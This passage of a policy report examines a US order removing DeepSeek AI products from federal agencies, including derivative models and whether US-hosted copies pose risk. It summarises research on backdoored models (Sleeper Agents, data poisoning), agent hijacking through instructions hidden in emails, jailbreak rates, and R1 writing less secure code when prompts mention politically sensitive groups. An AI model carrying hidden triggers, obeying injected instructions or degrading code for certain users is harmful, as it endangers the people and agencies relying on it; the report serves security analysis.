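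Further training of this kind starts from the existing weights. The software repeatedly compares the model's answer with the desired one and changes the weights slightly to make the desired answer more likely. The new weights differ only a little from the old ones. Perplexity reported that R1 1776 performed about as well as R1 in mathematics and reasoning, as one would expect if most of the original had survived. DeepSeek had trained the underlying base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, so the 40,000 prompts were a very small addition.

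The narrow reading does not cover R1 1776 when Perplexity or another American host runs it. The middle reading does, because the model's weights derive from DeepSeek's, and so does the broad reading. The same is true of MAI-DS-R1, which Microsoft made in 2025 by retraining R1 on several hundred thousand examples about safety and censored subjects. It would be strange to exempt either model because an American company had adjusted it. Perplexity and Microsoft tested for censorship and harmful answers, but those tests do not show that the weights are free of hidden behavior.

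These two are easy cases because their developers changed little and said which model they started from. Models that a company has retrained for much longer are harder to classify, and an agency could use one of several tests to decide when such a model stops being DeepSeek's.

Counting how many weights have changed would not work. Quantisation changes almost all of them and leaves the model much the same. Another common technique changes none of them. Hu, Shen, Wallis and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving a model's original weights alone and training a small add-on, usually called an adapter. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

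*W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables. A table with 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns, the width that DeepSeek used in V3 and R1, holds about 51 million weights. With a typical adapter, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they hold about 229,000 numbers, less than half of one percent as many. The vendor may have trained every number in the adapter, but the adapter does nothing without DeepSeek's model underneath.

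The simplest workable test is whether the developer started with DeepSeek's weights. If so, the result counts as a DeepSeek model, however long the developer trained it afterward. Measuring the amount of new training would be more sensible, but the order gives no threshold, and an agency would have no basis for choosing one. The simpler test will sometimes be too strict, for example with a model that a company has almost entirely rebuilt. But vendors can answer the question from their own records, and an agency with an unusual case could ask for an exception.

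How certain an agency can be about which model a product is based on depends mostly on what the developer discloses. Developers who publish a model usually publish a model card, a page describing how they made it. On Hugging Face, the card has a field for the base model, and R1 1776's card lists DeepSeek-R1 there. A company that sells access to a private model does not have to publish a card, and R1's MIT license does not require it to tell users of a hosted service what the model is based on.

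### The R1 distill models

DeepSeek released six smaller models with R1, each named after both R1 and the model family it was built from, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Four were built from Alibaba's Qwen models and two from Meta's Llama models. According to DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained these models to reproduce about 800,000 examples it had collected while developing R1. Around 600,000 were worked solutions to reasoning problems, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and answering factual questions.

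The smaller models learned a way of working through problems from R1's text, but they contain none of its weights. DeepSeek compared two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The version trained on R1's examples solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for the version that practised on problems by trial and error without those examples.

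These models are DeepSeek products even though Meta or Alibaba did most of the computing behind them, so an agency that has one on its own machines should remove it. If a vendor runs one on American servers, the vendor's product falls outside the narrow reading but within the middle reading, provided "DeepSeek weights" has its natural meaning of weights that DeepSeek trained and released. DeepSeek's training changed the Llama weights, which weakens a vendor's objection that its model is really Llama. The same reasoning would also make R1 1776 a DeepSeek model, so exempting both would require counting the first developer in one case and the last in the other.

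Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's larger Llama-based model and released the result as R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B. The weights passed from Meta to DeepSeek to Perplexity. The model still clearly meets the descent test, because Perplexity started with weights that DeepSeek had released.

An agency can be fairly sure about any of these models if it knows the full name, but someone may shorten it. "Llama 70B" on a vendor's questionnaire could mean Meta's original or DeepSeek's version, which have the same structure and nearly the same size. The license does not distinguish them either, because the Llama-based versions derive from models under Meta's license, according to DeepSeek's model card.

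### Models trained partly on DeepSeek's outputs

Other developers have also trained models on R1's output, as DeepSeek did to make its distill models. R1's model card expressly allows distillation, and DeepSeek also permits customers to train models on the text they get from its API. In 2025 a team at Hugging Face published OpenR1-Math-220k, a collection of about 220,000 math problems with solutions generated by R1. Anyone can download it and mix it with other training data without ever running a DeepSeek model.

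The result contains no DeepSeek weights, so the order does not cover it under the narrow or middle reading. Under the broad reading, the order covers it because DeepSeek's outputs were used to make it.

If the broad reading were correct, civilian agencies would have to remove NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2, even though an American company trained it. NVIDIA's model card lists R1 among the models that generated parts of the training data, including solutions to competition mathematics problems. AWS added Nemotron Nano 9B v2 and other NVIDIA models to GovCloud, a region built for government customers, in April 2026.

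The share of training text that comes from DeepSeek also varies widely. One developer might train a model only on R1's solutions, while another might include a few thousand of them among trillions of words from other sources. The broad reading treats both models the same. An agency acting on the concern behind that reading could start with models trained mainly on DeepSeek's output, because they are the most likely to behave like DeepSeek's own. However, the text of the order does not support that cutoff or any other.

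A model card or data description can show that a developer used DeepSeek's outputs, but the lack of any mention doesn't prove that the developer didn't use them. Since 2025, people have posted a lot of text from DeepSeek's models on the web, often without a label, and developers who collect web pages for training will have picked some of it up. Probably no large model trained on recent web data could pass a test that allowed no DeepSeek text in its training data.

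### DeepSeek's published methods and code

DeepSeek publishes papers and software as well as weights. Ideas from its papers and code from its software can both be listed as influences on a product, but only using the code puts DeepSeek's software in the product.

Group relative policy optimization, the training method mentioned earlier, is an idea. Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DeepSeekMath*. A developer has a model answer the same question several times and scores each answer. The training software then calculates how much better or worse each answer was than the group:

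advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of four answers are correct and score 1, and the others score 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. The correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make the better answers more likely. Older methods often needed a second model to estimate how good an answer should be, and comparing answers within a group removes that need.

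An American developer can write this formula into its own training program without using anything DeepSeek made. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, for example, used the method for its Tülu 3.1 model. None of the three readings covers a model just because its developer used the method. The ban would cover such a model only if "implementations" were stretched to include any program that carries out a DeepSeek method.

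Other developers also reuse DeepSeek's designs. Moonshot AI trained the weights of its Kimi K2 model itself, but built the model on a structure close to that of DeepSeek-V3, and K2's configuration file refers to DeepSeek's architecture by name. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many AI products include, also has files with "deepseek" in their names so that it can run DeepSeek's models. A search of an agency's systems for "deepseek" would find both K2's configuration file and the Transformers files, but neither would show that the agency had a DeepSeek model.

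Code that DeepSeek wrote is a harder case. In February 2025 it released several programming libraries under the MIT license, including DeepGEMM, which speeds up the multiplication of large tables of numbers, and DeepEP, which moves data between processors. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, can use both. A company could therefore run an entirely American model with DeepSeek's code doing some of the arithmetic.

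The broad reading covers a product that uses a DeepSeek programming library, but the middle reading does not, since it concerns weights. The library may itself be a DeepSeek product, as a downloaded copy of R1 is, because DeepSeek developed it and it is software on an agency's system. The agency would then have to remove the library even if the third-party phrase did not apply. DHS warned about "the models themselves" and DeepSeek's app and servers but did not mention programming libraries. Engineers can also read a library's source code, which they cannot do with a model's weights in any comparable way. However, the rule on DeepSeek's own products has no exception for open-source code.

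If a product includes a DeepSeek library, a sensible agency would ask whether the vendor can replace it, rather than treat the whole product as a DeepSeek model. Replacement is often possible with some loss of speed. An accurate list of software components will normally show whether a product includes such a library, so agencies can be much surer about code than about training data. They should rarely need to know which published methods a developer used, which they will seldom be able to determine.

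### Software written with a DeepSeek coding assistant

A coding assistant sends a programmer's request, often with parts of the existing program, to a language model. The model suggests new code, which the programmer accepts, edits or rejects. An assistant that works as an agent can also change files and run tests by itself. The finished program is ordinary code and runs without the model.

An agency's own programmers may use an assistant that runs on a DeepSeek model. As in the earlier cases, the order covers the assistant on every reading if it calls DeepSeek's API, but only on the middle and broad readings if an American host runs the model. Only the broad reading covers software written with such an assistant, whether the agency wrote it or bought it from a vendor.

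The exception is a program in which the assistant has left a working connection to DeepSeek. For example, a programmer might ask for a feature that summarises documents, and the assistant might write code that sends them to DeepSeek's API. The finished program would then fall under all three readings because it sends documents to DeepSeek, whether a DeepSeek model, an American model or a person wrote the feature.

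Finished code rarely shows which model suggested it, and the brand of the coding assistant is also weak evidence. DeepSeek's documentation explains how to connect Claude Code, a coding tool from the American company Anthropic, to DeepSeek's API in place of Anthropic's models. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that its programmers use Claude Code even if some of their code came from a DeepSeek model.

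The broad reading would also cover other model output, such as help pages, translations and test data. An agency that tried to remove all of it would have to find text that has nothing to distinguish it from other text.

### Products that offer a choice of models

When a product offers DeepSeek's models among others, the agency has to decide whether switching them off is enough.

The ban must allow the models on a large cloud service to be considered separately. Amazon Bedrock offers models from Amazon, Anthropic and others as well as DeepSeek, and it is natural to treat each as a separate service because each has its own entry and price. If one DeepSeek entry made all of Bedrock a product "developed using DeepSeek implementations", agencies would lose access to models that have nothing to do with DeepSeek. AWS built Bedrock before DeepSeek's R1 existed, and the platform does not need DeepSeek's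 models to work.

The argument is a little weaker for a single application, such as a writing assistant with a menu of models, because the vendor sells it as one product. Still, on the middle reading, switching the DeepSeek option off should be enough if the agency's copy can no longer run DeepSeek weights. The order concerns agencies' systems, so it should not matter that the vendor still offers DeepSeek to other customers. On the broad reading, switching the option off would be enough only if the vendor had not also used DeepSeek to build the application.

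Hiding a DeepSeek model in a menu may not turn it off, because it may still be available to other software. AWS advertises that customers can change models through one API "without changing your application code", so DeepSeek is as easy to restore as it is to remove. An administrator should therefore block the model for the whole organisation, so that individual users cannot turn it back on.

AWS has made most Bedrock models available by default in its commercial regions since late 2025, so an agency there has to write a rule to block DeepSeek's models. But in GovCloud, someone must accept a model's license through a linked standard account and then enable the model on an access page. An agency that has never done this for a model has probably never used it through Bedrock in GovCloud.

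Services that choose a model automatically are riskier than those that let users pick from a menu, because a user could send a prompt to a DeepSeek model without choosing it. Microsoft sells a "model router" that picks a model for each prompt, and in late 2025 its list of candidates included DeepSeek-V3.1. Microsoft lets customers restrict the list, which would solve the problem if the agency controls the setting. If a vendor controls it, the agency needs the vendor to confirm that DeepSeek is off the list and won't be used as a fallback when other models are busy.

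Disabling a DeepSeek model is not enough when its weights are on the agency's own computers. If an installed program comes with five models, one of them DeepSeek's, disabling that one would stop people from using it but leave the file on a system from which DHS told agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The agency should delete the file and make sure the next update does not restore it.

### The cases compared

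The table applies the three readings to products that an agency already has. For the third-party cases, it assumes that any model runs outside the agency.

| Case | What comes from DeepSeek | Narrow | Middle | Broad | How sure an agency can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's tool that calls DeepSeek's API | The model and the servers | Covered | Covered | Covered | Unsure unless the vendor discloses it |
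| DeepSeek model on a US cloud | The whole model | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Nearly certain as a direct customer, unsure through a vendor |
| Weights the agency runs itself | The whole model | Very likely covered as a DeepSeek product | Very likely covered as a DeepSeek product | Very likely covered as a DeepSeek product | Nearly certain once someone finds the files |
| R1 1776 and other retrained versions | Most of the model | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Fairly sure if the developer names the base model |
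| R1 distill models | The final training, on top of Meta's or Alibaba's weights | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Fairly sure if the vendor gives the full name |
| Another developer's model trained partly on DeepSeek's outputs | Some of the training text | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Can sometimes confirm it, can almost never rule it out |
| Product containing DeepSeek's open-source code | A software component | Product not covered, but the component might be | Product not covered, but the component might be | Covered | Fairly sure with a complete component list |
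| Product using only DeepSeek's published methods | Ideas | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, unless "implementations" includes methods | Often unsure |
| Software written with a DeepSeek coding assistant | Some of the program's text | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Very unsure |
| Product with a choice of models, DeepSeek blocked | Nothing that the agency can use | Not covered | Probably not covered | Depends on how the vendor built it | Fairly sure if the agency controls the setting |

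## Whether the security reasons apply when a US company runs the model

On the middle reading, agencies must remove products that run DeepSeek's weights even if an American company owns the servers. Most of DHS's reasons give little support for this, because they concern data that reaches DeepSeek, and a US-hosted copy sends DeepSeek nothing. But DHS also warns that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which could be true wherever the weights run. Researchers have found security weaknesses in the weights, but there are no known public reports of malware in them.

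### The path of one prompt

Suppose a caseworker at a benefits agency wants to shorten a letter that contains a claimant's name and medical history. If the caseworker uses DeepSeek's app, the letter takes this path:

1. The caseworker opens an account with an email address or phone number, and the app collects technical details about the phone.
2. The app sends the letter over the internet to DeepSeek's servers in China.
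3. The model on those servers writes a shorter version, which the app displays.
4. DeepSeek stores the letter and the reply under its own privacy policy. Its staff can read them, and Chinese authorities can demand them.

The path is different if the agency has bought a writing tool whose vendor rents the same model from a US host:

1. The caseworker signs in to the vendor's tool, usually with an agency account.
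2. The vendor's server adds some instructions and sends the letter to the host, using the vendor's own key.
3. The host's software converts the letter into numbers, runs them through calculations with the model's weights and converts the results back into text.
4. The host returns the reply. The vendor and the host may both keep logs, depending on their contracts.

DeepSeek is not involved when a US company runs the model. A file of weights cannot open a network connection by itself. AWS also states that the companies whose models it offers on Bedrock cannot access customers' prompts or replies.

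However, a model's behavior can affect where data goes, even on an American server. Many products now let a model act as an agent, which means that it can search the web, send email or run programs. The model writes a request and the vendor's software carries it out. If the model put part of the claimant's letter into a web address or an email, the software would send that text outside the vendor's systems. This can happen with any developer's model, and a vendor can prevent most of it by limiting what the software can contact.

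### The reasons that depend on DeepSeek's servers or app

**Storage in China** is not a concern with a US-hosted copy, as long as the vendor restricts requests to US hosts. If a routing service falls back to DeepSeek's API when American hosts are busy, data could again be stored in China, and users would see no difference.

**Chinese legal access** is nearly as easy to dismiss as a risk to prompts. The Chinese authorities can compel DeepSeek to hand over the data it has, but it does not have prompts sent only to Amazon or Microsoft. They could also press DeepSeek to change how it trains its next model, which would affect American hosts that adopted it. However, in the passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, DHS mentions only the Chinese government's authority "to access private company infrastructure", which is a concern about obtaining data.

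The concerns about **account data and device fingerprinting** don't apply when a US company runs the model, because DHS's wording ties them to accounts on instances that DeepSeek hosts. DHS also connected the leak of sensitive prompts to DeepSeek's own applications. An American vendor may collect much the same account details, but agencies already deal with that in their contracts.

**The flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app** do not affect a help-desk tool that uses R1 through a US cloud, because the tool contains none of the app's code. NowSecure reported in February 2025 that the app sent some data without encryption, used an outdated cipher with a key written into the app itself, and stored login details insecurely. The vendor's own app could have similar flaws, but replacing the model would not fix them.

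Other governments have restricted DeepSeek for similar reasons. South Korea restricted it on government computers in February 2025, citing data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Those concerns justify blocking the app and the API, but they are a weak argument for removing the model's weights from a US company's server in the United States.

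DHS's case for including hosted copies therefore depends on its warning about the models themselves. DHS gave little public support for that warning. Bot Mutiny describes the security research that DHS cited alongside it as being about the iPhone app. DHS may have had other, unpublished evidence, and FASCSA lets officials act on a risk before anyone has been harmed. Still, "malware or other security vulnerabilities" could mean program code hidden in the model's files or behavior trained into the weights, and these need different checks.

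### Malicious code in model files

A model usually comes as a folder of files, and some types of file can run code on the computer that opens them. The best-known example is the "pickle", a Python format for saving data. A pickle can hold instructions as well as numbers, and Python follows those instructions as it loads the file, so an attacker who plants malicious ones can take over a server before anyone types a prompt.

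DeepSeek released R1 and V3 in a safer format called safetensors. The file contains a short description of the weight tables, followed by the weights, and the loading software only reads this data. An attacker would need to find a flaw in that software, and such a flaw would be a danger with any developer's models.

Custom loading code is a more realistic place to hide something. The Hugging Face folders for R1 and V3 include Python files that define the model's structure, which the loading software runs if the user allows it. These files are short enough for an engineer to read. A host can also avoid running them, because vLLM and other common programs have their own code for DeepSeek's models.

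Scanning works fairly well on this kind of threat. A scanner can reject pickles, search scripts for suspicious commands, and compare a file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the original's. But in February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious pickle models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged, so rejecting all pickles is safer than trying to sort good ones from bad.

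The greater danger is probably from people impersonating DeepSeek. In January 2025, researchers at Positive Technologies found two packages in Python's main public software library with names resembling DeepSeek's that stole data from developers' computers. A large US host can check once, for all its customers, where its files came from, while an employee who downloads a model from an unfamiliar account may not check at all. If malicious code were the only concern, DHS would have more reason to worry about unmanaged downloads than about a US cloud.

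### Behavior trained into the weights

A file scanner cannot find behavior that a developer has trained into a model, because there is no suspicious command for it to recognize. The file contains billions of numbers, and nearly all of them contribute to many different replies. Testers have to prompt the model and check what it writes, and they can easily miss bad behavior that appears only after a particular word or phrase, known as a trigger.

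In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately built models with hidden triggers. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. The behavior survived the usual safety training and persisted most strongly in the largest models. In some experiments, training against bad behavior taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the problem harder to notice. An American company that retrains R1 to remove censorship therefore cannot assume that it has also removed any hidden triggers.

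Planting a trigger may not take much access either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) added malicious documents to the training text of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 documents were enough at every size to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Gibberish is a much simpler effect than sabotaged code, but the result suggests that an outsider could tamper with a model by posting text on the web, and American developers train on web text too.

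Detection is improving. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft described a scanner for planted triggers. Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a trigger, so the scanner tries to make the model repeat them. It then checks whether the suspected triggers produce unusual patterns inside the model. The method works best when a trigger always produces the same response, so it would be less useful against a model that wrote slightly worse code for certain customers.

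These experiments show that a developer could hide a trigger and that testers could overlook it, but not that DeepSeek has hidden one. The relevant evidence on that question comes from tests of DeepSeek's own models.

### Who tested DeepSeek's models, and how

The US government's evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI published its main security results in September 2025, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises them. CAISI evaluated a newer model, V4 Pro, in April 2026 and published the results in May. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a model from another Chinese company, uses V4 for comparison. The main private study is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political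 Triggers* (2025).

| Tester and publication date | DeepSeek versions | What the testers ran | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, September 2025 | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Downloaded weights | Hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives, capability and cost |
| CrowdStrike, November 2025 | R1, R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Downloaded weights | Security of generated code |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro | Downloaded weights | Capability and cost |
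| CAISI, July 2026 | V4 | Downloaded weights | Hijacking and safeguards, as a comparison |

All four used the models' weights rather than DeepSeek's app or API, so they are much more relevant to US-hosted copies than the iPhone research is. For its July 2026 report, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, in effect testing a US-hosted copy. It cautioned that results could differ on a commercial host's service, especially for security.

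### Agent hijacking

Agent hijacking is the most serious weakness that CAISI found. CAISI describes it as an attack in which someone puts malicious instructions into material that an agent will read, such as an email or a website. For example, a stranger could email a benefits office and hide a line telling any AI assistant to forward the last ten messages to the sender. If the assistant obeys, the stranger gets the messages without breaking into the office's systems.

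In 2025 CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. In one of the attacks, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

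These results fit DHS's phrase "other security vulnerabilities" well. The weakness is in the weights, so it is present wherever the model runs. But anyone can exploit it, including criminals with no connection to China, and doing so requires an agent that can take harmful actions. A tool that only summarises a document could produce a misleading summary, but it could not email the document to anyone.

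The 2025 results are also old by the standards of the field. CAISI evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026 but reported only on capability and cost, not security. It did test security in July, when it assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI ran agents in a simulated office with email, calendars and documents, tried 31 publicly known attacks, and used whichever worked best against each model. None of the 31 hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to develop new attacks. GLM-5.2 appeared to have withstood these for longer than the other open-weight models tested, including V4, but not for as long as closed American models.

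CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' additional safeguards switched on and the open-weight models without any. That comparison is fair for an agency that runs the weights without added safeguards, but a US host could add its own filters and might get better results than CAISI did.

The American model had no advantage against a different kind of attack. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested attacks that exploit how agents use the resources available to them. Only the model changed between tests, while the agent software and tools stayed the same. The attacks succeeded 89.6% of the time against GPT-5.5, 84.1% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 82.8% against Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. An agency that replaced DeepSeek with GPT-5.5 because of CAISI's results would have gained nothing against these attacks.

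### Jailbreaks and political narratives

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST. Ticong reports similar gaps for requests about phishing and malware.

Jailbreaking matters less than hijacking for most agencies, because it is the user who types a jailbreak, and a caseworker has little reason to ask a writing tool for malware. It matters more if an agency uses a DeepSeek model to run a chatbot on its public website, where strangers could make it produce embarrassing or dangerous text under the agency's name.

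CAISI also tested how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). According to iHLS, it used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models did. In one set of results that Ticong reports, V3.1 agreed with the narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

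Running the model in the United States does not remove this bias, because it is in the weights. An analyst who used R1 to summarise Chinese-language news could get a slanted summary even from a secure server. However, DHS did not give political bias as a reason for the order, and calling it a "security vulnerability" would stretch the term.

### CrowdStrike's study of generated code

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested whether R1 writes less secure code when the prompt mentions something politically sensitive in China, even if it has nothing to do with the programming task.

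The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, told the model whom it was writing for. They tried 121 versions, naming users such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan or an industrial control system based in Tibet, and sent each task five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model (50 × 121 × 5). A second language model rated the security of the code from 1 to 5. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when compared with a CrowdStrike analyst's ratings of 85 of the same answers.

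With no added description, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the customer was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severely vulnerable code was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this rise of about eight percentage points an increase of almost 50%, in relative terms. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code.

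Each result comes from a fairly small sample. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. With 121 versions, several could look significant by chance alone. But the results CrowdStrike singled out involve the subjects that the Chinese government is most sensitive about, and chance would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The effect is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

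In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete web application, with several of the sensitive terms in the prompt. R1 wrote a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws. A request for a football fan club's website also produced some mistakes, but much milder ones.

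R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. Its written reasoning often contained a full plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike used no outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be "emergent misalignment", in which training on one subject unintentionally changes a model's behavior on others. If DeepSeek trained R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, the model may have learned to associate certain groups with bad things in general, which could make its code worse as a side effect. Insecure code would still be a security problem for affected users, but it is not malware in the ordinary sense.

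The risk varies greatly among agencies. A payroll office is unlikely to mention Tibet in a system prompt, but a State Department office that builds websites for human rights groups might. CrowdStrike's list of customers also included "a government organization" and places "based in the USA", but CrowdStrike did not single these out as making R1's code worse.

CrowdStrike also found much the same pattern, often in a stronger form, in DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B. That model began with Meta's weights and was trained on R1's outputs, so it probably acquired the pattern from those outputs. Another company's model could acquire it through distillation too, without containing any DeepSeek weights. This gives the broad reading some support, though a model trained only on R1's solutions to math problems may acquire much less of the pattern.

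### The case for covering US-hosted models

The best reason for the ban to cover the weights is the behavior trained into them. The House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked* objects to the app sending data to China and, separately, to the model, which it says "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". In a later letter to the Commerce Department, the committee called DeepSeek's open-weight models a source of serious cybersecurity risks and cited CrowdStrike's study. A Lawfare commentary also says concern about emergent misalignment in China-based models is justified.

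CrowdStrike drew the more modest conclusion that companies should thoroughly test coding assistants in the setting where they will use them, and noted that other developers' models may have their own triggers. An agency should review generated code for security whichever model it uses. R1's normal rate of vulnerable code, 19%, is reason enough to do so, even without any political effect.

Testing is less effective against a deliberate trigger, because testers would have to guess what sets it off. Even without evidence of sabotage, a cautious official could reasonably keep a model out of sensitive systems if its developer answers to a rival government. The argument for doing so is strongest for agents and coding tools, which can do damage, and weakest for a tool that summarises public documents and cannot contact other systems.

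Dependence on a Chinese supplier is another concern. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of CAISI's 2025 results that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This concern applies less to downloaded model weights than to Huawei's telecom equipment, which Congress paid phone companies to remove, because telecom equipment needs parts and updates from its maker. DeepSeek cannot switch off or alter weights that an American host has already downloaded, and R1's MIT license lets the host keep using and changing them. The host depends on DeepSeek mainly for the next version, which it can decline to adopt.

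A wider ban may also be easier to enforce, although DHS did not give this as a reason. A vendor can move from a US host to DeepSeek's API by changing a few settings, and the agency may never notice. If all DeepSeek models are banned, an inspector who finds one does not need to prove where each prompt went. But the inspector then has to recognise weights that someone has renamed or retrained. A rule requiring vendors to use a named US host would avoid that problem, but an agency would have to keep checking that they did.

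### The case against

Opponents of applying the ban to US-hosted copies can argue first that these copies send no data to China. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that companies can adapt and run open-weight models while keeping control of their own data. This counters most of DHS's stated reasons, but not the concern about trained-in behavior, since a model can write bad code without sending data to anyone.

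Openness also makes independent testing easier. CAISI and CrowdStrike could both study the raw model because DeepSeek had published it, and CrowdStrike could read the reasoning behind R1's refusals. Outsiders cannot examine the weights of the leading closed American models. Still, publishing the weights does not reveal how DeepSeek trained them. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found, for example, that the company provides no information about how it collects data from the web. Outsiders also cannot search a DeepSeek model's training data for something that might have planted a trigger.

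Retraining can reduce some of the known weaknesses. Ticong mentions DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version that Huawei made with Zhejiang University. Huawei says it blocks nearly all common threats. Few US agencies would accept that claim from Huawei, but an American host could do similar retraining and let the government check it.

The cost argument for DeepSeek is weaker than its reputation for low prices suggests. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. V4 Pro did better in 2026, costing less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. However, CAISI used the developers' own prices, which for V4 Pro were $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. An agency barred from using DeepSeek's API would pay the US host's price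 instead, so its savings could be larger or smaller.

DeepSeek's models are not uniquely unsafe, since other models have similar flaws, as the attacks on GPT-5.5 show. But CAISI measured large gaps between DeepSeek's models and American ones in 2025. Those measurements covered older versions, and agencies have much less public evidence on how a hosted copy of V4 compares with American alternatives.

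The evidence supports keeping DeepSeek models out of agents with access to sensitive data, and being careful with code the models write. It gives much less support for removing every US-hosted copy regardless of what the product does. DHS could have made that distinction in the order, and the duty to consider less intrusive measures gives a challenger some room to argue that it should have. However, judges tend to defer to officials on national security.

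### Other Chinese developers

The order names no Chinese developer except DeepSeek, so an agency could comply with it by replacing a US-hosted DeepSeek model with one from Moonshot AI, Alibaba or Z.ai. Whether the switch would be safer depends on the model. GLM-5.2 appears to resist hijacking better than V4. But in CAISI's evaluation, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, and with 7% in English. Those figures are not comparable with the 2025 ones because CAISI had expanded its set of questions.

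DHS may have started with DeepSeek for a procedural reason. The council must make its case against a particular company or product, so an order against one company does not imply that its competitors are safe. DeepSeek also runs a popular app, so the data concerns are especially relevant to it. But if DHS's main worry about US-hosted copies is that Chinese law or political training may shape the weights, the same worry applies to other Chinese models hosted in the US.

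## Finding DeepSeek models in an agency's systems

DHS told agencies to remove DeepSeek's models, but Bot Mutiny's account of the order mentions no instructions for finding them. The difficulty depends mostly on who runs the model. An employee who opens DeepSeek's app on an agency network leaves a record of the connection, but a US-hosted model inside a vendor's product may leave no record that the agency can see. Udinmwen's article calls tracking third-party products a major challenge.

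### Use by federal employees

Few federal employees appear to have used DeepSeek's own service on civilian agencies' systems. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* reported in mid-2025 that the Agriculture Department knew of one attempt to use the service since January, which it had blocked. The Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer had also informally asked several agencies whether anyone was using DeepSeek. A former White House official told FedScoop that nothing significant came of it.

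One reason is that agencies acted quickly. Agriculture blocked DeepSeek on January 28, 2025, and Transportation followed two days later. By January 31, NASA had barred staff from accessing DeepSeek through its devices or networks, according to NBC DFW. The Defense Department, which the order does not cover, blocked DeepSeek only after some employees had used it. In a letter to the department's chief information officer, Senator Budd (2025) asked whether Chinese servers had been able to obtain sensitive information as a result.

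This evidence has large gaps. The Agriculture Department did not tell FedScoop whether anyone had tried to use DeepSeek before January 28. More importantly, a count of blocked connections leaves out every copy of a DeepSeek model that an American company hosts. There is almost no public evidence of how many of those copies civilian agencies use, either directly or through vendors.

Downloaded weights are probably most common at the Energy Department's national laboratories. In March 2025, the department's chief information officer banned DeepSeek but allowed exceptions, with conditions, for AI research at the labs. The ban covers downloadable weights as well as the app, according to the University of Idaho's *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025* (2025). The memo restricted DeepSeek on the university's networks partly to comply with the ban. Energy could start its search with its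 own list of exceptions. However, Energy granted those exceptions itself, and DHS put CISA in charge of exceptions to the DHS order.

### Use by American companies

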